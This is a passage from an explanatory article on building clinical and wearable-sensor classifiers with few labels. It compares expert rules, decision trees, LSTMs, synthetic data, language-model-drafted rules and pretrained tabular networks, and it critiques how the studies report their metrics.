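With 180 stress events from 18 people, a network can easily overfit. Moser and colleagues tried to prevent this with synthetic data. They used a method that Ehrhart, Resch and colleagues (2022), in *A Conditional GAN for Generating Time Series Data for Stress Detection*, had developed on 280 stress windows from the same kind of experiment. The method trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers and a label, "stress" or "no stress", into an artificial 16-second recording. A discriminator learns to distinguish real recordings from artificial ones.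 Whenever it succeeds, training adjusts the generator to make its next recordings harder to detect. Generators often end up repeating a few convincing recordings, so Ehrhart and colleagues added a term that rewards different outputs for different random inputs.

In Ehrhart and colleagues' own test, 800 synthetic recordings per label raised the recall (sensitivity) of an LSTM from 54% to 73%. The network detected 61 of the 84 stress windows in the test set, up from 45, while its precision (positive predictive value) fell from 87% to 82%. These figures are probably too favourable, because they are the best results reached during training, and windows from the same people appeared in both the training and the test data.

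Ehrhart and colleagues also asked five experts to sort real recordings from artificial ones. The experts were right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Two small neural networks were right 59% and 62% of the time, so the artificial recordings differed from real ones in ways the experts could not see.

A generator cannot supply reactions it has no basis for, such as slow responses when none of the 18 training volunteers responds slowly. It can also copy quirks of its small training set, which a classifier trained on its output will then learn. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023) proposes a partial remedy, which is to train several generators from different random starting points, train one classifier on the output of each, and average the classifiers' predictions. Separate generators are unlikely to make the same mistakes, so averaging cancels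 some of their errors.

Moser and colleagues adopted this scheme with five sets of synthetic data. Van Breugel and colleagues designed it for people who have no access to the real data, and in their experiments the averaged classifiers came close to one trained on real data but did not outperform it. Moser and colleagues instead mixed synthetic recordings with real ones, and the evidence for doing so comes mostly from their own results.

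### Three events in a hundred

For each of three tests, Moser and colleagues picked ten of the 28 volunteers at random for testing and trained the network on the other 18. No one was in both groups, which is an improvement on the 2022 design. A detection counted as correct if it came between two seconds before and six seconds after a blast. The table gives averages over the three tests, each with 100 blasts. The false alerts are calculated from the recall and precision in each test.

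| Method | Recall | Precision | False alerts per 100 blasts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 73.3% | 32.3% | 154 | 98.1% |
| LSTM, conductance only | 60.7% | 40.4% | 90 | 98.6% |
| LSTM, conductance and temperature | 63.3% | 40.5% | 93 | 98.5% |
| LSTM with synthetic data | 76.3% | 36.2% | 135 | 98.1% |
| LSTM with synthetic data and extra averaging | 73.7% | 38.4% | 119 | 98.2% |

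The best network detected three more blasts in a hundred than the rules did. It scored higher on two of the tests (68 to 64 and 81 to 74) and lower on the third (80 to 82). The last row shows what Moser and colleagues call their final model, which averages over several LSTMs as well as over the synthetic datasets. Its recall was almost the same as the rules', but it raised about a quarter fewer false alerts, which seems more useful than detecting three more blasts in a hundred.

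The paper's abstract claims a larger gain in precision, 7.18 percentage points, which comes from subtracting the 28.7% given for the rules in the discussion section from the network's 35.9%. However, the results table and the text beside it put the rules at 32.3%, which reduces the gain to 3.6 points, the figure in the paper's conclusion. (The network's three results in the table average 36.2%, so 3.9 points would be more accurate.) The figures evidently differ because one part of the paper was corrected and the others were not.

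Without synthetic data and averaging, the LSTM caught fewer blasts than the rules in all three tests, but it also raised far fewer false alerts. Lowering any detector's alert threshold makes it catch more blasts and raise more false alerts. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 0.49 for both the plain two-signal network and the version with synthetic data, and 0.45 for the rules. So the synthetic recordings may mainly have made the network raise more alerts, which a lower threshold might have done without them. Moser and colleagues give results at only one threshold per model, so readers can't check this.

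Moser and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the generator for each test without the ten test volunteers. If they did not retrain it, some information about those volunteers could have leaked into the training data. The rules may have had a similar advantage, since the group tuned them on people who went through the same air-horn protocol.

The signal itself probably limited both methods. One test volunteer visibly reacted to only four of the ten blasts, leaving no visible response to detect after the other six. In the 2022 study, the five experts recognised 74% of the real stress windows they saw, about the same share as the rules or the networks detected here. The false alerts have a similar explanation. The rules raised roughly one a minute per person, which is at the low end of the rate at which skin responds spontaneously. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since one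 of Kyriakou's volunteers said that not knowing when the next blast would come was stressful in itself.

### Why 98% accuracy is no achievement

Every method in the table has an accuracy of 98% or more, although even with the best method about three in five alerts were false. As with other rare events, the many moments without a blast inflate the accuracy. Recall, precision and accuracy together imply that each test included roughly 7,600 to 10,000 moments, of which only 100 were blasts. A wristband that never raised an alert would be about 99% accurate, which is higher than all five methods.

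The accuracy ranking is also close to the reverse of the recall ranking. The LSTM that used conductance alone missed the most blasts but had the highest accuracy because it raised the fewest false alerts.

In the 2023 evaluation, the revised rules had a recall of 81% and a precision of 46% on 16 test volunteers. Both were much better than in 2024, but accuracy was lower, at 93%. This is possible only if the 2023 evaluation counted far fewer quiet moments for each blast. When events are rare, a detector's accuracy depends more on how the researchers divided up the recording than on how well the detector works.

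### What the network relied on

Moser and colleagues used integrated gradients, a post hoc method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), to find out which parts of the signal influenced the network's output. The method compares the recording with a baseline that represents the absence of signal, in this case a string of zeros. Because of how the researchers scaled the data, the zeros represent a flat line at the person's average.

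The calculation starts from the flat line and scales the recording up in small steps until it reaches full size. At each step it measures the gradient, which is how much the network's output would change if the value at one particular second rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all the steps and multiplies the average by the actual value at that second. *TIMING* (2025) gives the formula for time series with a zero baseline:

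$$\text{IG}_t = x_t \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_t}\, d\alpha$$

*F* is the network's output, *x* is the recording, and α runs from 0 (the flat line) to 1 (the full recording). Using the whole path matters because small changes to the recording barely affect the output when the network's prediction is already highly confident. The gradient at the full recording can then be almost zero even for the seconds that led to that prediction.

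Suppose a toy detector multiplies the size of the rise by the size of the recovery. With a rise of 0.5 and a recovery of 0.8, its output is 0.4. The gradient for the rise equals the recovery at each step, which grows from 0 to 0.8 and averages 0.4. Multiplying this average by the rise of 0.5 gives the rise a credit of 0.2. The same calculation for the recovery gives 0.25 × 0.8, also 0.2. The two credits add up to the output of 0.4 because credits always add up to the difference between the outputs for the recording and the baseline, a property called completeness.

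Moser and colleagues averaged the credits over all the stress windows in a test set. Conductance counted most during the rise to the peak and the recovery after it. Temperature contributed little at the start of the window and slightly lowered the probability of stress towards the end. The network therefore relied most on the same part of the signal as the experts' rules, which helps explain why the two performed similarly.

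Adding temperature made little difference either. It raised the plain network's recall by 2.7 points, or eight more blasts detected over three tests, and seven of those eight were in a single test.

This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence that the network hadn't relied on something irrelevant. The published plot comes from one network in one test, and averaging hides any person for whom the network relied on something else. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. For wearable heart monitors, *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a resting heartbeat instead of zeros, and that heartbeat has to be aligned in time with the recording under study. The plot also leaves out the false alerts, which a user would most want explained.

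### Hand-designed features for heart recordings

The Salzburg rules and network ended up using much the same features. Experts have spent decades refining features for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and a network can do worse on these recordings. Bickmann, Plagwitz and Varghese (2024) compared the two approaches in *Benchmarking Approaches*, using PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 ten-second ECGs. The task was to assign each ECG to one of five classes: normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance, thickened heart muscle, or changes in the part of the trace that follows each beat.

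One model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs were measurements from an ECG analysis program developed at the University of Glasgow. The other, a deep network called InceptionTime, learned from the raw traces. When both were trained on the same 6,150 ECGs, XGBoost reached a balanced accuracy of 70.9% and the network 64.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of correctly identified cases in each class, so the large normal group can't dominate it. Bickmann and colleagues then trained the network on all 13,456 available training ECGs, and its balanced accuracy was still only 66.4%, though on a wider set of test recordings.

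The network's results also varied by more than six percentage points between training runs on the same data. It trained for at most 20 passes through the data, without pretraining on unlabelled ECGs, so deep learning could do better than this.

The result supports using expert features but not readable models, because Bickmann and colleagues allowed XGBoost up to 500 trees, too many for a person to follow. They explained its predictions with SHAP, the kind of post hoc method also used on deep networks. The user gains an explanation in terms of familiar measurements instead of points on a trace.

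The features were also available for only 46% of the ECGs, possibly because the program could not find the landmarks it needed in the rest. Bickmann and colleagues suggest using a neural network for those recordings. A hospital that relied on the features alone could have no result for the patients with the most unusual heartbeats.

### A small decision tree for newborns on ventilators

A newborn on a ventilator sometimes tries to breathe in while the machine is still letting air out, and the ventilator fails to detect the attempt. These ineffective efforts are stressful for the baby, and repeated ones can prolong intensive care. Oprea, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing a rule-based decision tree to an LSTM network*, tried to detect them from airflow measured 125 times a second. They had 2,665 labelled breaths from ten infants, 1,428 of which contained an ineffective effort.

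Clinical experts told Oprea and colleagues how to recognise an ineffective effort from the outward flow of a breath. Normally the flow peaks and then dies away, but an ineffective effort makes it drop quickly and then pick up again. The team calculated two numbers for each breath, the largest pick-up relative to the peak and the sum of all the pick-ups. A two-level decision tree then learned the cut-offs from the labels. They compared the tree with an LSTM they had built earlier for the same data.

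| Result on 533 test breaths | Decision tree | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Sensitivity | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| Specificity | 83.9% | 91.1% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Oprea and colleagues call the LSTM's superiority marginal, which is true of its accuracy, since it classified only about eight more of the 533 breaths correctly than the tree did. But the tree wrongly flagged 16% of the normal breaths and the LSTM only 9%, a difference that would matter on a ward. More than half the breaths in the study contained an ineffective effort. If only one in ten did, 40% of the tree's alerts would be correct, compared with 54% of the LSTM's. A higher cut-off might reduce the tree's false alerts, but the gap in AUC suggests that it would then miss more efforts than the LSTM.

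The tree's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer labels. With 20% of the training data, about 430 breaths, it was as accurate as the LSTM with 60%, about 1,280 breaths. This is the strongest evidence in the three studies that rules lower the number of labels needed. It makes sense because the experts had already reduced each breath to two numbers, so the tree only had to learn where to put a few cut-offs.

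Oprea and colleagues still preferred rules for such a sensitive use, partly because the tree shows which numbers and cut-offs led to each decision. The tree also helped them find similar breaths with different labels, an inconsistency that a network might have learned to reproduce. They had built a display for the LSTM that highlights the important parts of a breath. People in a small user study found the idea intuitive but did not always find the individual explanations meaningful. The team did not test the tree's explanations on users, so its advantage here is a plausible assumption.

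### Ten volunteers and ten infants

The Salzburg study cannot establish a difference in recall as small as three points. Even if all 100 blasts in a test were independent, chance alone would give each recall figure a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The blasts were not independent, because a person who barely sweats will be hard to read on all ten. The rules' recall ranged from 64% to 82% depending on which ten volunteers were in the test, a spread six times the gap between the methods. The three tests were not independent of each other either, because each used ten volunteers and there were only 28, so some people must have been in more than one.

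Both methods clearly do better than chance, since alerts scattered at random at the same rate would have caught fewer than one blast in five. It also seems unlikely that either method is far better than the other, at least for healthy, seated people and a sudden noise. The data cannot show how well either method would work for a worried patient at home, or for someone climbing stairs, whose skin conductance rises for reasons other than stress.

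The newborn study has thousands of breaths but even less variety, because they come from only ten infants. Its test set contains exactly a fifth of the breaths, which suggests that the team split the data by breath rather than by infant. If so, both models had already trained on breaths from the babies they were tested on. Oprea and colleagues note that the tree's results varied less across parts of the data and suggest that it might generalise better. That would be a good reason to choose the tree, but consistent results on breaths from the same ten infants are only weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

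## Learning from ten to three thousand patients: rules drafted by a language model

The decision tree for newborns needed fewer labels than the neural network, largely because experts had left little for it to learn from them. Statistical theory gives a rough estimate of the size of this advantage. A recent method tries to gain the same advantage without an expert by asking a large language model which measurements and cut-offs matter.

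### How many patients it takes to choose a rule

Any rule can look good on a few patients by luck. Its measured error, the share of labelled patients it gets wrong, may be well below its true error, the share it would get wrong among all patients of the same kind. Luck matters more when an algorithm tries many rules and keeps the one that happened to do best. For a list of *H* possible rules, this many labelled patients are enough:

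$$n \ge \frac{\ln H + \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

If the patients are independent draws from the population, the measured error of every rule on the list is then within ε of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap larger than ε to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For *H* rules, the chance that at least one has such a gap is at most *H* times that limit. Setting $2He^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to δ and solving for *n* gives the formula.

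The table uses ε = δ = 0.05, which means an error estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| What the labels must decide | Possible rules | Patients that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one expert-written rule works | 1 | 740 |
| Which of ten saved rules is best | 10 | 1,200 |
| Which point score is best | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 6,750 |
| Which weights a million-weight network should have | 2 to the power of 32 million | 4.4 billion |

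The point scores here resemble those that RiskSLIM searched to build 2HELPS2B. Each uses six of 24 findings, with whole-number weights from −10 to 10, and raises an alert at a fixed total. There are 134,596 ways to choose the findings and 21⁶, or about 86 million, ways to weight them. The earlier count of nine trillion left out weights of zero. Searching all these scores takes only nine times as many patients as checking one rule, because the formula depends on the logarithm of *H*. Doubling the list adds 139 patients. Greater precision adds more, since halving ε quadruples every number in the last column.

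The bound is cautious, so an algorithm may well find a good score with far fewer than 6,750 patients. Multiplying by *H* ignores the overlap between rules, although two scores that differ only in whether they give a finding 7 or 8 points will make nearly the same mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for a rule that is wrong half the time, and smaller error rates are easier to estimate. The guarantee also covers the trillions of bad scores that no algorithm would choose. But the formula is too optimistic for much health data, because it assumes independent patients from the population where the rule will be used, and thousands of breaths from ten infants don't meet that condition.

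The 4.4 billion in the last row assumes a million weights of 32 bits each and treats every possible setting of them as a separate rule. It is a poor predictor of how many labels a deep network needs. Networks routinely do well with far less data, and the sleep-staging network described earlier reached 85% accuracy with 64 labelled nights. The formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient, but fewer may be enough. Training also reaches some patterns much more easily than others, because it changes the weights in small steps. How far this explains the success of large networks is still unsettled.

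### How a language model drafts the rules

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, use a language model to narrow the choice. Their method, MHL, takes a table with one row per patient and produces, in five steps, a short computer program that classifies new patients.

1. A statistical probe summarises each measurement in the training data, including its average, its range and how strongly it goes with the outcome. It takes the measurements one at a time, because estimates of how they interact are unstable in small samples.
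2. For the medical-knowledge probe, the language model receives a description of the task and the names of the measurements, but no patient data. It returns a table giving each measurement's expected link with the outcome, the medical reason, a suggested cut-off and a level of confidence.
3. The language model uses both sets of information to write a first program, which can be a set of if-then rules or a point score.
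4. MHL runs the program on the training patients and shows the language model a sample of the mistakes. It also points out patients whom the previous version had classified correctly. The language model may then adjust one or two cut-offs or weights, or add or remove at most two rules. The step repeats for a set number of rounds.
5. MHL saves every version that passes its software checks, even if it does worse than the one before. At the end it picks the version with the best results on a separate set of labelled patients, the validation set.

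The finished program runs without the language model. For a short example, take the diabetes guidelines that Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, present as two rules. In MHL's format, a first version could look like this:

```python
def predict_v0(features: dict) -> int:
    # Obesity and high blood glucose: severe risk
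    if features["bmi"] >= 30 and features["glucose"] >= 126:
        return 1
    # Normal weight and low blood glucose: low risk
    elif features["bmi"] <= 25 and features["glucose"] <= 100:
        return 0
    # The guidelines do not cover anyone else: no alert
    else:
        return 0
```

Lines that begin with a hash sign are comments for human readers. A result of 1 means diabetes and 0 means no diabetes. Suppose the training data include a woman with diabetes who has a body mass index of 27 and a glucose of 160. The program returns 0 for her, so the next version might add a rule that returns 1 whenever glucose is at least 150. A doctor could read the new rule and object to it.

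In one real run on 3,000 intensive-care patients, the first version caught about 95% of the positive cases but had a specificity of only about 15%. Small edits improved the balance, and MHL eventually chose the tenth version. Xu and colleagues write that "validation feedback" drove these edits, but in describing the method they write that the language model never receives validation results. If it did receive them, the validation patients were in effect extra training data.

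The software checks that each program has valid syntax and loads properly, but not that every path through it works or that the medical reasons in the comments are true.

### CORELS, a rule learner without medical knowledge

Of the ten methods compared with MHL, the most informative is CORELS, which also produces readable rules but learns them from the data alone. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, which learns if-then rule lists like the one in the wearable-patch example. CORELS produced the three-rule list that Rudin used for predicting re-arrest. The list predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no re-arrest for everyone else.

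CORELS starts from a set of yes-or-no conditions and searches for the rule list with the lowest training error plus a penalty for each rule. It builds lists one rule at a time. Like RiskSLIM, it discards any unfinished list whose extensions cannot beat the best complete list so far, so it also ends with a proof that no permitted list does better on the training data.

With ten patients, such a proof is worth very little. An irrelevant yes-or-no condition that behaves like a coin toss has a 1 in 512 chance of separating ten patients perfectly, in one direction or the other. Among 512 such conditions, on average one would look like a perfect rule. Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on thousands of cases, so their results don't show that it works on ten.

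### Results from 10 to 3,000 patients

Xu and colleagues used two datasets for the main comparison. One came from UK Biobank, a large research collection, and was used to identify depression from substances in the blood. The other came from CCID, a private intensive-care database. They trained each method on 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients and averaged the results over three runs. Half the patients in every training, validation and test set had the condition.

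Their headline measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. With ten training patients, MHL had an F1 of 0.623 on the depression data, against 0.411 for CORELS. On the intensive-care data, MHL scored 0.685 and CORELS 0.520. MHL had a higher F1 than CORELS at every training size on both datasets. Boosted trees and some neural networks overtook MHL with more training data. With 3,000 patients on the depression task, for example, the boosted-tree program LightGBM reached 0.688 and MHL 0.621.

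A program that called everyone positive would score higher than MHL's 0.623. It would catch every case, so its recall would be 1, and half its alerts would be correct, so its precision would be 0.5. Its F1 would be

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.667$$

On the depression data, MHL stayed below 0.667 at all six training sizes. Xu and colleagues evidently knew about this problem, because when LightGBM called everyone positive after training on ten patients, they marked its score of 0.667 as a failure and left it out of the ranking. They did not apply the same standard to MHL's scores.

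F1 has this weakness because it doesn't count the healthy people a model correctly does not flag. With ten training patients, MHL's depression program had a sensitivity of 78.1% and a specificity of 28.5%, so it flagged more than 70% of the people without depression. If one person in ten had depression, about 11% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 10% if people were picked at random. CORELS had a sensitivity of 37.6% and a specificity of 58.1%, which is slightly worse than guessing.

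Accuracy is a fairer measure here because the groups are equal in size, so guessing and calling everyone positive both score 50%. It is misleading when events are rare.

| Accuracy by number of training patients | Depression: 10 | 100 | 3,000 | Intensive care: 10 | 100 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHL | 53.3% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 64.1% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| CORELS | 47.8% | 57.0% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 70.8% | 71.3% |
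| Explainable Boosting Machine | 53.1% | 57.0% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 52.9% | 57.7% | 67.1% | 51.9% | 69.7% | 75.2% |
| FT-Transformer (deep network) | 53.3% | 54.7% | 64.3% | 54.7% | 71.2% | 74.4% |

On the depression data, no method learned much from ten patients. A test on 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a score of 53.3% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Ordinary logistic regression did slightly better, at 55.5%.

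The intensive-care result is much better evidence for MHL. With ten patients, its 64.1% was about six points ahead of the next-best method, and its program had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 49.7%. With 50 patients, however, the Explainable Boosting Machine reached 70.3%, compared with 68.0% for MHL. The Explainable Boosting Machine is also readable, since it adds up a separate curve for each measurement, and it learned those curves without a language model. From 100 patients upwards, even CORELS classified more people correctly than MHL on both datasets, despite its lower F1. With 500 intensive-care patients, MHL's accuracy fell to 60.8%, lower than with ten.

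### The other thousand labels

The "ten-patient" programs depended on 1,010 labelled patients, because at every training size MHL chose the final program with a validation set of 1,000 more. The theory implies that a hospital would need about 1,200 patients to be sure of the error rates of all ten saved versions to within five percentage points, so 1,000 is a sensible number. With only ten patients, it would have little idea which version was best. Xu and colleagues gave every method the same split of the data, but describe in detail only how MHL used the validation patients. A fairer test of learning from ten patients would limit each method to those ten for both training and choosing the final model.

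Two further experiments have similar problems. One imitated rare events by training on 1,000 intensive-care patients, of whom about 20 had the condition. On a balanced test, XGBoost caught 1.5% of the cases, while MHL caught 76% with a specificity of 59%. The cut-off may partly explain XGBoost's low figure, because it raised an alert only when its predicted risk exceeded 50%. A model trained on data in which 2% of patients have the condition will seldom predict a risk that high, even if it ranks patients well. Xu and colleagues did not lower the cut-off for the other models or report AUCs, which don't depend on it. MHL sometimes failed under this imbalance too. On the depression data, with 3,000 training patients, it flagged 97% of the healthy people in the test.

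The other experiment imitated a change in the criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each method had to adapt to new measurements with only 40 labelled patients for training. MHL had the highest F1, 0.685, but its accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 63% to 66% for the six other methods. The adapted program caught 89% of the cases but had a specificity of 29%, so it was again close to classifying every patient as positive.

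### Where the medical knowledge comes from

MHL's gain with ten intensive-care patients probably came from medical knowledge in the vast amount of text used to train the language model. Ten patients are too few to show which level of a blood test is dangerous, but textbooks and papers report such levels. In terms of the formula, this knowledge rules out most of the possible programs before any labels are used. The published findings rest on large numbers of labelled cases, but the hospital doesn't have to label those patients again.

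Xu and colleagues tested this partly by removing the probes. With ten intensive-care patients, accuracy was 57.0% without either probe, 57.1% with the statistical one alone, 58.3% with the medical one alone and 64.1% with both. So the combination seems to matter, perhaps because the data help the language model decide which of its general ideas apply. But in the depression results, the medical probe alone reached 55.6%, higher than the two together. With neither probe, accuracy was 50.3%, yet the F1 was again 0.623, the same score that MHL reported for its full method.

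A more direct test would disguise the names of the measurements, so that the language model saw "measurement 7" instead of a familiar blood test. None of the four settings included this test. If the gain comes from medical knowledge, disguising the names should remove most of the gain. The difference between the datasets fits that explanation, since medicine has well-established cut-offs for many intensive-care measurements but few for diagnosing depression from blood chemistry. But this is only one comparison, and the depression task was harder for every method.

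The choice of language model also affects the rules. Seven models from four families, each working with 1,000 training patients, produced programs with accuracies from 54.5% to 60.6% on the depression data and from 62.0% to 70.7% on the intensive-care data. Part of this spread is chance, since the default model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, scored 67.5% on the intensive-care data in this experiment and 70.8% in the main one, with the same number of training patients.

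A neural network can also help to find readable rules. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on each of six datasets and identified the original measurements behind its most useful internal features. They then fitted small decision trees to those measurements. On five datasets, the resulting rules performed better than rules learned directly from the data. On one of these, a diabetes dataset of 768 women, the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from 0.62 to 0.78. On the smallest dataset, with 184 patients and 1,811 measurements, the rules did worse, and this average fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Training the network required labels and used no outside knowledge, so the approach is less promising when labels are very scarce.

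### Networks trained on invented tables

The strongest evidence against the idea that scarce labels favour rules comes from TabPFN, a family of networks pretrained for tables. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with it. Researchers also pretrain networks on raw sensor signals, but TabPFN's pretraining uses no real patient data. Instead, a program generates artificial tables with made-up relationships between columns, and the network is trained to predict the missing labels in each table from the labels provided.

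A hospital then gives the trained network data on its own labelled patients and a new patient, and the network returns the new patient's risk without changing its weights. The number of weights is therefore misleading here. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version with 53 million weights for classification, but the hospital doesn't need its labels to set any of them.

TabPFN-3 makes its prediction by comparing the new patient with the labelled ones. In simplified form, the risk is

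$$p = \sum_{n} \alpha_n y_n$$

Here *y* is 1 for a labelled patient who had the event and 0 for one who did not. The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for patients the network scores as more similar to the new patient. If three patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two had the event, the predicted risk is 80%. A user can follow the final sum but not how the network calculates similarity, which is also true of ProtoPMed-EEG, the network that shows similar EEGs.

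TabPFN has improved quickly. The first version worked well with up to about 1,000 rows, while TabPFN-3 handles up to a million. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) cites a *Nature* study in which the second version outperformed all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The advantage appears to be greatest on small tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 outperformed the boosted-tree program CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets, and that its lead tended to shrink as the datasets grew. These datasets are not medical, but the pattern is what one would expect if pretraining substitutes for labels.

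The clinical evidence is more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes results for TabPFN-3 and boosted trees on eight medical datasets, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 | 0.828 | 0.819 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.819 | 0.817 |
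| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 | 0.792 | 0.789 |

On the remaining three datasets, the methods scored almost the same. TabPFN-3 leads on diabetes and heart disease by less than the margins given with the scores, and trails on the two intensive-care datasets by more than those margins. A hospital shouldn't assume that the pretrained network will be best for its own patients, especially in intensive care. But these results don't support the view that deep networks are bound to fail on small clinical tables.

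Good ranking is also not enough if a doctor needs an accurate probability. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, notes that early clinical studies found TabPFN at least as good as logistic regression and boosted trees at ranking patients. Ebrahim compared the newer TabPFN-3.5 with a form of logistic regression that stays stable when events are few, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. The average distance between predicted and true risk was equivalent for the two methods in 44 of 48 scenarios, by margins fixed in advance. TabPFN-3.5 was better in the other four, where labels were scarcest. Each of these scenarios had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six patients with the event.

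Its advantage there did not make the probabilities reliable. When 3% of patients had the event, at most half of the simulated training samples gave either method risks close to the truth on Ebrahim's three calibration measures, even with 3,000 patients. With event rates of 10% and 30%, between 63% and 83% did. On real data, every model's calibration suffered when the new population's event rate differed from the original's. Adjusting the predictions with 500 labelled local patients largely fixed this, but in the simulations, using only 100 could make calibration worse. A hospital that adopts a pretrained network may therefore still need several hundred labels of its own before doctors can rely on the network's risk estimates.

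## Smartwatch heart alerts and networks trained on unlabelled data

The networks for small tables were pretrained on synthetic data. Companies that sell watches can instead pretrain on recordings from real people, as Apple has done. Its 2018 irregular-pulse alert used an easy-to-understand rule that required repeated irregular readings. Its 2025 high blood pressure alert uses a deep network trained mostly on unlabelled signals.

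### Five irregular readings out of six

Atrial fibrillation (AF) makes the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly. It is a leading cause of stroke, and many people with it notice no symptoms. According to Apple (2020), its watch looks for AF by shining green light into the wrist and measuring the changes in blood volume with each pulse. This signal is called a photoplethysmogram (PPG). Every two to four hours, if the wearer keeps still, the watch times the gaps between pulses and plots them as a tachogram. In a normal rhythm at rest, the gaps might be 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99 seconds, while in AF they might be 0.62, 1.10 and 0.75 seconds.

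Software then classifies the tachogram as irregular or not. If it is irregular, the watch takes further readings as often as it can, at least 15 minutes apart. If five out of six consecutive readings are irregular within 48 hours, the watch alerts the wearer. If two readings are not irregular before that, the count restarts.

The repetition is there to raise specificity, as Turakhia, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Rationale and design of a large-scale, app-based study to identify cardiac arrhythmias*, explain. Suppose the software wrongly calls 10% of a healthy person's readings irregular, and that each error is independent of the others. After the first error, an alert requires four more irregular readings before two normal ones. The chance of that is

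$$0.1^4 + 4 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 \approx 0.00046$$

or about 1 in 2,200. For a person in constant AF whose readings come out irregular 90% of the time, the same sum gives 92%. Real errors are not independent, since someone with frequent extra heartbeats will probably produce one irregular reading after another. The rule also has a cost. Five readings at least 15 minutes apart take an hour, so a single shorter episode will not normally trigger an alert.

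Apple publishes the five-out-of-six rule but calls the method for classifying a single tachogram "proprietary", so it is a black box to outsiders, who can't tell whether it is a simple threshold or a learned model. Apple still needed labelled data, and its development studies included 2,300 people without AF and more than 500 with it. Because dark skin absorbs more green light, Apple also checked 1.3 million tachograms from 1,124 people and found no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones.

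### The Apple Heart Study

Stanford University researchers tested the alert in an Apple-sponsored study. Participants were US adults with no known AF who joined through an app. Anyone who received an alert could talk to a doctor by video, and the doctor could have an ECG patch mailed to them. The participant wore the patch for up to a week and mailed it back. The numbers below come from Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) and from MedTech Dive, a trade news site.

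| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 |
| Received an alert | 2,161 |
| Had a first video visit | 945 |
| Qualified for a patch by post | 658 |
| Returned the patch | 450 |

Only 21% of the people who received an alert returned a confirmatory recording. The researchers had expected more, and they missed their target for statistical precision.

About a third of the returned patches showed AF. Some of the other alerts may still have been correct, because AF comes and goes, and people put the patch on an average of 13 days after the alert. Apple tested the algorithm more directly in 226 participants by running it silently while they wore both the watch and the patch. The algorithm reached its alert threshold in 57 of them. The patch showed AF at the same time in 45 of the 57 (79%), and it showed AF or another clinically relevant rhythm disorder in 56.

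With 57 people, the 79% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. It may also overstate the accuracy of a first alert, because everyone in this group had already received one and the patches found AF in 94 of the 226, a far higher rate than among watch owners in general. These counts also imply that at least 37 of the 94 triggered no alert during the week.

The study was not designed to measure how many cases the watch misses. MedTech Dive reports that 3,070 of the 293,015 participants who completed the final survey without ever receiving an alert said they had since been diagnosed with AF, which is more people than received an alert in the entire study. Nobody checked these self-reports against medical records, and some respondents may have worn the watch very little, so the figure can't be used to estimate sensitivity. But it is a good reason not to assume that someone who gets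 no alert doesn't have AF. The study also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the alerts prevented any strokes.

### Training a network to recognise people by their pulse

Apple later used a neural network in its AFib History feature for a related task, estimating how much of the time a person with diagnosed AF spends in that rhythm. Innolitics' *Atrial Fibrillation History Feature*, a summary of the regulatory file, describes a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the signal. The network had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 98.8%. Irregular gaps between heartbeats practically define AF, so an expert could at least have specified the pattern to detect. High blood pressure has no comparably simple signature in the pulse.

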